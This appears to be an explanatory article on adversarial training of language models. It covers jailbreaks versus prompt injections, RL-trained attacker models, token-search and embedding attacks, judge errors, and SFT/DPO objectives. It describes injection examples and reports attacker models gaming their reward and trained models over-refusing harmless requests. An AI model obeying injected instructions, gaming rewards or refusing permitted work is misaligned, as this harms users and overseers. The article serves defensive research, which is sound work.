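# Training language models on generated attacks to reduce rule violations

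## Rules, attacks and adversarial training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Companies that release such models set rules for what the models may say or do, and train them to follow those rules. Some users look for inputs that make a model break the rules, and so do some outsiders, who plant text where the model will read it. Developers therefore attack their own models first, which is called red teaming. They then add the successful attacks to the training data, together with the behaviour they wanted instead. Training a model in this way on attacks against itself is called adversarial training.

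A developer can only train on the attacks it has, and people who attack the model after release will mostly use different ones. The method is worth using if the retrained model also breaks fewer rules under attacks that weren't in its training data, without losing too much usefulness.

### Rules and violations

A rule is a stated limit on what a model may say or do, set by its developer or by the business that deploys it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules, such as the ban on detailed steps for making a biological weapon, rank highest, and neither a business nor a user can lift them. Instructions from a business that builds a product on the model rank next. In the document's examples, a shop tells the model not to bring up other stores' products, and a tutoring service allows hints on an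 algebra problem but never the full solution. The user's requests rank below those of the business. Text from a web page, a file or a tool has no authority unless someone higher up grants it some.

Much of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of defaults rather than rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard limits from defaults such as tone, which a user may change by asking, so a model that swears because the user asked it to play a pirate has not broken a rule. The Model Spec also changes over time. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

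AI agents, which can send emails, run code or buy things for someone, need limits on their actions as well as their words. OpenAI requires an agent to stay within a scope shared with the user, which sets which sub-goals it may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. An action outside that scope breaks the rule even if it seems to be in the user's interest.

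Researchers at OpenAI have put this ranking into symbols. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from $B_0$, the set of all possible responses, and work down from the highest authority. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that the $i$-th source of instructions would accept, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset, \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

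The model should follow an instruction if at least one response satisfies both it and the higher-ranked instructions already in force, and ignore it otherwise. An attack is a low-ranked input that gets the model to violate higher-ranked instructions.

Someone or something then has to decide whether a given output is a violation. People did this for Sparrow, a dialogue model from DeepMind. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed each participant one short rule, such as a ban on financial advice that still allowed general questions about investment. The participant talked to the model, tried to make it break that rule, and then marked whether it had. Raters sometimes disagreed, even though they were judging only one narrow rule.

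For rules that code can check, a program is a more consistent grader. Guo and colleagues attached Python grading code to each of their training tasks, which works well for rules like "never reveal this PIN" or "output valid JSON". They left out jailbreaks for harmful content because code cannot grade those objectively.

For such cases developers mostly rely on a judge model, a second language model that evaluates the output. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines the judge as a function that takes the response and the attacker's original request and returns true or false. It uses the original request rather than the disguised version the attacker sent, since the disguise may hide what the attacker was after. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful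 attack, and that attacks can fool judges too. These errors affect both violation rates measured with a judge and models trained on its verdicts.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user writes the attack and wants the forbidden output. In a prompt injection, the attack is in material that the model reads while doing something for the user, such as a web page or an email, and is meant to divert the model from the user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes such attacks to a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

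The distinction matters for training because the correct behaviour differs. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak because a refusal breaks no rule, though a better reply may exist. For example, when a user demands the full solution, the algebra tutor can offer a first hint instead.

A model that responds to a prompt injection by refusing the task fails the user. In one example in the *Model Spec*, the model is sorting blog comments into spam and not spam. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note telling language models that it is relevant and not spam. Obeying the note would let the spam through, while refusing to answer would leave the blog's owner without a classification and show attackers how to stop the system from working. The model should answer "yes, spam", as it would without the note. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) builds this into training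 at OpenAI by rewarding the target model, the one under attack, for resisting the injected instruction and for completing the original task.

A model that ignored every instruction in outside material would miss legitimate ones. A coding assistant, for example, should normally follow the conventions in a project's README file, but that same file can also contain a hostile instruction. OpenAI tells its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage.

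Papers use these terms differently. Wallace and colleagues also call it "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override a business's instructions. By the definition above, that is a jailbreak, because the user writes the attack and wants its result.

### Why ordinary safety training leaves gaps

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, whether or not they also train them on attacks. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why this training fails under attack. The first is that a model's objectives compete. Training rewards the model both for following instructions and for being safe, and an attack can frame a forbidden request so that the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to refuse.

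Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from far more text than it learns refusals from, so it can understand a request in a form in which it has never seen a refusal. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that a model may refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack but comply when the same request is translated into a less common language or put in the past tense. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such failures to overfitting to the patterns in the safety data, and hypothesises that attack techniques a model resists individually may succeed in combination.

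OpenAI similarly says of its own models that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Training on generated attacks is an attempt to cover the missing situations.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

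$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{a \in S(x)} L(\theta, a, y) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The network's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker replaces $x$ with an altered image $a$ from an allowed set $S(x)$, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small fixed amount. The inner maximum is the largest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change to the image. The outer minimum means that the trainer chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

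This formulation is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If the trainer could push the whole expression to nearly zero, practically no attack in the allowed set would work, including attacks nobody had thought of. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside that set.

For images, the inner problem is manageable. Pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient of the loss shows which small changes increase it. An attack can take many such steps, returning to the allowed set whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, which suggests but doesn't prove that the search was getting close to the true maximum. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, but accuracy on small colour photographs was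 only 46%.

Researchers trained dialogue models against attacks before they had a formula for doing so. For Sparrow in 2022, Glaese and colleagues collected conversations in which people tried to make the model break its rules, trained a second model to predict violations from them, and used its predictions as part of the reward in further training. When people then probed the retrained Sparrow, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations.

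Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, date the first formal version for language models to work by Mazeika and colleagues in 2024. It can be written as

$$\min_{\theta} \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{(r,h,s)}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid a^*) + \log\big(1 - p_\theta(h \mid a^*)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big] \Big\}$$

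$$\text{with } a^* \in S(r) \text{ chosen so that} \quad p_\theta(h \mid a^*) = \max_{a \in S(r)} p_\theta(h \mid a).$$

In the safety data, $r$ is a harmful request, $h$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and $s$ is a safe answer. The set $S(r)$ contains the attack prompts considered for that request, and $a^*$ is the one that makes the harmful answer most probable. Training on the first expectation raises the probability of the safe answer under that attack and lowers the probability of the harmful one. The second expectation is over ordinary instructions $u$ with good answers $v$, and is needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise score very well.

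### Why a finite collection stands in for the worst attack

Finding $a^*$ is hard because text is made of discrete tokens, so a gradient can't be followed in small steps as it can with pixels. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) classes the search as a hard combinatorial problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible 20-token additions to a prompt.

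The search for attacks on a language model has no natural boundary. Rando and colleagues argue that an attack on an image classifier is only interesting if the picture still looks the same, which justifies limiting the size of the change. But a forbidden output from a language model is a violation whatever prompted it, so a jailbreak can take any form and any length. Researchers also have no agreed quantity to maximise, because nobody has a formula for "harmful". They instead use something measurable, such as the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to the request.

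*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and colleagues, 2024) gets around the first difficulty by perturbing the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, rather than the text itself. Gradients can guide the search there, which takes orders of magnitude less computation, and the resulting robustness can carry over to attacks in text. Fu and Wang have since proved, for a much simplified model, a bound that helps explain why. The choice of prompts still matters, because the search only covers inputs close to the requests it starts from.

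In practice developers gather a finite collection of attacks that people or other models have written, and train on those. Call the collection $\hat A$ and the full set of possible attacks $A$. Since $\hat A$ is only part of $A$,

$$\max_{a \in \hat A} L(\theta, a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a).$$

A model can therefore have a low loss on the collected attacks and a high loss on some attack outside the collection, so the guarantee no longer holds. Hu and colleagues distinguish two possible problems. The search may miss the most damaging version of a given request, or the requests in the training set may poorly represent what people can write. They attribute failures on simple rewordings to the second problem. If they are right, a stronger search around the same requests won't fix those failures.

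Automated search for attacks has improved considerably. Rando and colleagues wrote earlier that manual attacks beat automated ones, but in 2026 GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did. Its attacks are still only samples from $A$, so they don't prove that no worse attack exists.

### The training loop

With the exact maximum out of reach, developers run a loop:

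1. Attack: people or an attacker model write inputs meant to make the target model break a rule.
2. Judge: a person, a program or a judge model marks which outputs are violations.
3. Convert: the developer turns the successful attacks into training examples by attaching the correct behaviour, or a way to score it.
4. Weight: the developer decides how much these examples count against ordinary data, including harmless requests that resemble attacks.
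5. Retrain: the target model trains on the mixture.
6. Test: the developer attacks the retrained model with inputs absent from training and checks that it still does its normal work.

The usual measure for the last step is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that end in a violation. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 tasks and succeeds exactly once on 40 of them, the rate is 4% by attempt but 40% by task. Wallace and colleagues, for example, report the share of test cases with at least one successful attack.

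Retraining methods include supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs an attack with a finished answer, and the model learns to reproduce that answer. Preference training uses two answers to the same attack, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The worse answer can be the violation that the attack produced.

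In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No one has to write example answers, but what the model learns then depends on how its outputs are scored. Guo and colleagues warn that a model trained to keep a password secret can earn its reward by refusing whenever a password comes up, even when the password isn't confidential and the user is entitled to it.

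## How attacks are generated

At first, people wrote all the attacks. This is slow, so later methods use language models or search programs to write them, and one method trains the model without writing any attacks.

### Crowdworkers and experts

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, which is a simpler target than a chatbot. They asked online crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would mark safe but that would be unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers had two tries for each point they could earn and saw how the classifier labeled each message, so they could learn where it was weak.

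In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 messages written to fool the classifier, then retrained the classifier on them. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with less than 3% of the messages written to fool the classifier. Those messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

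Dinan and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive. On attacks held back from the three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On ordinary offensive messages, the classifier trained on attacks scored lower, at 83.7 against 88.0. The attacks were therefore worth collecting, though the test covered only new wording from the same kind of attacker.

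*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) applied the idea directly to chatbots. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a bot into unsafe replies and labelled each reply safe or unsafe themselves. This produced 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 messages from both sides. Both datasets were still in use in 2025, when a competition's organisers converted them to a common format (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025).

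Human attackers are expensive, and for some rules they have to be experts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company recruits outsiders who know a science, a language or a region's politics. The company also has to decide which version of the model they attack. Attacks on an early version without safeguards show what the model can do, but they may not reveal gaps in the safeguards added later. Sometimes a tester finds behaviour that no rule clearly covers, and the company must first decide whether it wants a new rule. OpenAI also expects answers to become harder to judge as models become more capable, because the people judging them will need to know more.

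### Competing teams

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which Amazon had five university teams build automated attackers and five others defend a coding model with 8 billion parameters that Amazon supplied. An attacker won a conversation if the model wrote code with a security flaw, wrote malicious code or gave detailed help with a cyberattack. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender. The organisers discarded incomplete conversations, which left 19,683 of the 20,000.

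The organisers designed the scoring to stop attackers from winning with repetitive attacks and defenders from winning by making the model much less useful. They multiplied an attacker's success rate, counted by conversation, by a diversity score that was higher when its successful attacks shared fewer words. They multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness relative to the original model, so a defender that kept 90% of the original usefulness kept only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of its score.

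This only partly worked. Conversations from different attacking teams differed slightly more in meaning than conversations from the same team (an average distance of 0.32 versus 0.29). But most attackers found it easier to elicit flawed code than malicious help, and in the later tournaments they concentrated on flawed code. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates on the different violations, which stays low if any one rate is low.

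Labelling conversations took more resources than generating them. The teams' systems produced over 96,000 conversations, and most runs took less than ten hours, but the organisers labelled only the conversations from the official tournaments.

### Prompted language models

In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to attack another. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of this approach, in which the attacker model writes many attacks, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the successful ones.

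The classifier limits what the developer can find. Most classifiers of this kind detect content such as offensive language and advice on crime. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attacker trained on such a classifier's outputs might only learn to elicit profanity, and that the classifier would probably miss an agent leaking private data.

Their own method starts from a goal stated in plain language. A large model produces specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request and a rubric with which a judge can recognise success. By combining the examples with the disguises, they obtained 36,220 different prompts asking the attacker for an attack. (WildTeaming takes its disguises from real users' conversations instead.)

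Prompting a model to write attacks requires no training, but many models do it badly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers on GPT-4.1 and counted the share of harmful goals they achieved. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, achieved 23% with a single message. A newer model that reasons before it answers achieved none, because it often recognised the task as an attack and held back. Two models altered to remove their refusals achieved only 14% and 22.5%, so a model that is willing to attack is evidently not always good at it.

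### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can acquire that skill by practising on the target. It writes an attack, the target responds and a judge scores the response. The simplest reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the target's output is a violation,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both the Nvidia group and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The attacker makes $G$ attempts at the same goal, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

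$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative advantage.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is

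$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(0.75)^2 + 6(0.25)^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

If all eight attempts fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. In that case, Bullwinkel and colleagues set every advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. This is a serious problem at the start of training, when a well-defended target may refuse every attempt.

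Both groups therefore give partial credit. The Nvidia attacker gets the lowest reward for output that contains no readable attack, slightly more for a properly formatted attack that fails, and a high reward for one that works. At Microsoft, a judge grades the target's response between 0 and 1. It also grades the attack for coherence, keeping to the goal and following the assigned strategy.

Even with partial credit, the Microsoft attackers sometimes cheated by answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues added an automatic check that sets the attack's own grade to zero if the attack contains signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

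Training raised the share of goals that Qwen2.5-14B achieved with a single message from 23% to 79%. When the attacker could send up to five messages and adapt to each reply, the share rose from 59% to 90%. The five-message attacker still achieved between 82% and 93% of goals against three other models it had not trained against. A developer could therefore train one attacker and use it on several targets.

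The Nvidia attacker also improved on goals that were held out of its training, as measured by separate detectors. Padmakumar and colleagues trained it from a small model that already had safety training, so a developer doesn't need to start from an uncensored model.

Training an attacker through practice takes a lot of compute, since every attempt requires a run of the attacker, a run of the target and at least one judgement. Trained attackers also tend to settle on a few strategies, so OpenAI has rewarded them for producing attacks that differ from earlier ones.

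### Token search

A search program can generate attacks without a language model to write them. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens in the string, keeping the changes that make the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The most common version uses gradients, so it needs access to the target's weights. The resulting string is usually gibberish to a human reader.

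Xhonneux and Günnemann estimate that one such attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, the training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces computation by keeping a pool of old attacks and updating them periodically. Its whole training run still took 299 times as much computation as one that perturbs the model's number vectors. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller gap in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. A training step with token search needed about 4, 5 and 20 times as much computation on three models, but these models only classified film reviews as positive or negative.

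Strings produced this way resemble each other more than they resemble anything a user would type, and the harmful requests they start from are often similar in style. Xhonneux and Günnemann found that a model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data. Earlier tests had missed this because they measured safety with the usual chat formatting and usefulness without it.

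### Training without attack text

Continuous adversarial training is an alternative that requires less compute. During training, it slightly shifts each token's embedding, the numbers that represent the token, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. The shifted numbers usually don't match any real token, so nobody could type the attack into a chat window, and the developer has no text to store or inspect.

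As before, $r$ is a harmful request, $h$ the harmful answer and $s$ a safe one. If $e(r)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the request, the program looks for the shift

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta_j\| \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } j}{\arg\max} \; p_\theta(h \mid e(r) + \delta).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps each embedding close to where it started. Xhonneux and Günnemann set it to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding and took ten gradient steps per attack. The model then trains on

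$$\min_\theta \Big\{ -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(r,h,s)}\Big[\log \frac{p_\theta(s \mid e(r)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(h \mid e(r)+\delta^*)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big] \Big\},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are ordinary instructions and good answers, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the attacks. The first term favours the safe answer over the harmful one even when the embeddings have shifted. It differs slightly from the 2024 objective given earlier, which lowered the harmful answer's probability through $\log(1-p)$. Xhonneux and Günnemann tried that form too, but found no setting that made a model robust and left it useful.

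The developer generates these attacks without a judge, because the harmful answer is fixed in advance. This limits the attacks, since the developer needs a harmful answer for every request.

The search for the shift still takes much of the computation. He et al., who shifted numbers deeper inside the model, put it at about two-thirds of the total for eight steps. They reduced computation by 30% on average by running the search on a slimmed-down copy of the model and retraining only a tiny set of added parameters. However, token-search attacks on their largest classifier succeeded 15% of the time with this method, compared with 2% with the full method.

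#### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang tried to improve continuous training by using their theory. The bound they proved on the error under attack grows with

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound falls when training allows larger shifts (a larger $\epsilon$) and rises when singular values are very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$, which pulls the singular values towards their mean $\bar\sigma$, and called the method ER-CAT.

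Six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were trained with plain continuous training and with ER-CAT, then tested on 100 harmful requests under six attacks. Four of the attacks use token search, and two disguise the request in ordinary language. Each attack prompt got five attempts, and a judge model classified each one as a success or failure. To measure usefulness, another model compared the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

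The table gives both measures in per cent. The attack success rates are by attempt and averaged over the six attacks.

| Model | Attack success: original | Plain continuous | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Plain continuous | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
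| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

The training data contained no attack text, so even the strategies were new to the models, yet the average attack success rate still fell for all six models. Training took less than 19 minutes per model. But all six became less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness with either method.

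Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. ER-CAT kept Vicuna and Mistral more useful but somewhat easier to attack, and did the reverse for Llama-2 and Qwen. It did worse on both measures for Llama-3.1 and Gemma, though only slightly for Gemma.

Fu and Wang also used different values of $\alpha$ for the two methods, 0.5 for plain training and 0.1 for ER-CAT. ER-CAT therefore put less weight on the attacks, which alone could explain why some models stayed more useful. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 on two of the models had no consistent effect. The case for continuous training in general is stronger than the case for this refinement.

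### Selecting the attacks to keep

Attack methods that generate text produce a lot of it, much of which isn't useful for training. Developers usually keep only the attacks that a judge marks as successful, then remove duplicates and incoherent text.

Whether two attacks count as duplicates depends on how similarity is measured. Goyal and colleagues considered comparing attacks by meaning but chose word overlap because they wanted to reward rewording. Word overlap catches near-copies, but it treats the same trick in different words as a new attack. Padmakumar and colleagues compare the attacks' embeddings, which is better at catching paraphrases.

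Coherence is a reasonable requirement for attacks written by a language model, and the Microsoft judge's coherence grade could serve as a filter. But the same filter would remove most of the output of a token search, including attacks that work.

Developers can also train a model on attacks that failed. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 9,942 competition conversations in which the defender had written no flawed code. On a separate test, the share of secure code rose from 72.6% to 86.0%. Fine-tuning on 13,336 conversations in which the defender had given no malicious help raised refusals of malicious requests from 57.1% to 73.9%. These conversations already contain correct behaviour, so nobody has to write it. But neither test measured whether the model also refused harmless requests more often.

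#### How judge errors get into the data

Successful attacks are often rare, so even a fairly accurate judge can add many false positives to the training data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts produce real violations, and the judge flags 90% of violations and 5% of harmless outputs. It will flag 18 violations and 49 harmless outputs, so almost three-quarters of the attacks recorded as successful will actually have failed. If the developer then pairs each of these failed attacks with a refusal, the model learns to refuse prompts that it had already handled acceptably. The model also gets no training against the two successful attacks that the judge missed.

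*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' labels with people's on this kind of material. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had classified as harmful. Four other judges graded a balanced sample of these and did little better than chance on average. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Because the first judge had already removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals, these results reflect judges' accuracy on the pool from which a developer selects training attacks, not their accuracy in general. They suggest that a second judge would remove few of the first one's mistakes.

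One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any output, so each additional attempt is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it fell to last place after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

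An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts is also rewarded for finding outputs that only look harmful to the judge. The study included a token search guided by a judge's score, and people did not consistently rate its outputs as more harmful as the search went on. Reinforcement learning carries the same risk because the judge supplies the reward.

Human labels are better but still noisy. In the Amazon competition, three annotators with cybersecurity experience voted on each conversation in which a code scanner had found no flaw. Goyal and colleagues report the votes for 3,900 conversations. A majority called 593 of them successful attacks, but 369 of those votes were two to one, so requiring unanimity would have discarded 62% of the attacks.

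## How attacks become training examples

A successful attack gives the developer an input and a bad output. To train on it, the developer also needs an example of the right behaviour or a way to score the model's new responses to that input.

Sparrow's rule "Do not offer financial advice" still allows general questions about investment. Suppose a user who has inherited £20,000 asks whether to put it all into one company's shares, and the model declines to advise. The user then asks the same question about a character in a story, and the model replies that the character should buy the shares. A judge marks this as a violation. The developer has to find a better reply and decide what kind of training example to make from the dialogue.

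### Choosing the target answer

The easiest target to produce is a fixed refusal, since the developer can attach the same one to every attack. In this case, though, a refusal would withhold general information that the rule allows. A better reply would explain why it is risky to own only one company's shares and suggest seeing a financial adviser. Training on fixed refusals also teaches models to begin with stock phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model, began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

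A stronger model can write a fuller answer, but its answers need checking too. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared possible teacher models by how often each gave a harmful answer to the training prompts. Larger models gave harmful answers less often.

The developer can also take the answer from the target model, by sampling several replies to the same attack and keeping one that a judge accepts. This produces no training example if the attack succeeds every time. Glaese and colleagues used a similar method with people as judges. From probing conversations, they selected the model's replies that broke no rule and that raters considered at least good, and fine-tuned the model on them.

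A neater solution for prompt injection is to record what the model does when the injection is absent. Suppose the model is summarising a web page about savings accounts that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular fund. The developer deletes the instruction, lets the model write its summary, and then pairs the original page with that summary as the target response. Nobody has to write an answer, and the model doesn't need to be able to resist the attack yet. But the target is only as good as the model's normal work, so this method can't teach it a task it already fails.

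*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the source of the training answers matters. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against injections three times, once each with answers from the model itself, GPT-5, and text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model. The table gives the results in per cent. The win rate compares the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. SEP tests instruction following, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents that use tools such as email and banking.

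| Measure | Before training | Own answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ordinary instructions | 44.2 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 57.7 |
| Attack success by task, SEP | 99.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 36.2 |
| Attack success by task, InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 28.5 |
| Attack success by task, AgentDojo | 14.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 7.7 |

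Training on the old model's answers made Llama hard to attack but nearly useless as an agent. Training on GPT-5's answers kept Llama useful but left it much easier to attack than training on Llama's own answers did. The researchers attribute this to the difference in style between GPT-5 and Llama. Their method also trains Llama against a bad answer from the same source as the good one. Llama would seldom phrase a bad answer the way GPT-5 does, so making GPT-5's bad answer less likely may have little effect.

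The rise in completed tasks from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model. Training happened to stop it from leaving out tool calls or repeating them in a loop, and the researchers couldn't determine why. Three other models completed one to two percentage points fewer tasks after the same training.

### Three forms for one failed dialogue

Call the financial conversation up to the user's last message $a$, the reply that recommended the shares $h$, and an acceptable reply $s$.

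#### Supervised pair

A supervised example consists of $a$ and $s$. If $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the acceptable reply and $s_{<t}$ the tokens before it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid a) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid a, s_{<t}).$$

The supervised training example doesn't include the bad reply. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) consider this the main weakness of supervised training against attacks. When a classifier has two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$ different replies of 50 tokens, so making one of them more likely may hardly change the probability of the bad reply.

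Supervised training of Llama-7B lowered the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −140 (lower means less likely). Training that also penalised the bad answers lowered it to about −300, without making the good answers less likely.

Supervised training also gives the model no feedback on its own attempts. If every example about money ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever money comes up, and the loss won't correct this unless the developer adds examples that answer harmless questions about money.

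#### Preference pair

A preference example contains all three parts, $a$, $s$ and $h$. The obvious loss would be the difference between the two log-probabilities, but training on that tends to produce incoherent text. Developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which measures each answer against the model before training, $p_0$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid a)}{p_0(s \mid a)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid a)}{p_0(h \mid a)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

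The constant $\beta$ is 0.1 in SecAlign. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training makes the acceptable reply twice as likely as before and the share recommendation a tenth as likely, the bracket becomes $\log 2 + \log 10 = \log 20 \approx 3.0$, and the loss falls to about 0.555.

The loss would be the same if the acceptable reply had become half as likely and the recommendation one-fortieth as likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to give the acceptable reply.

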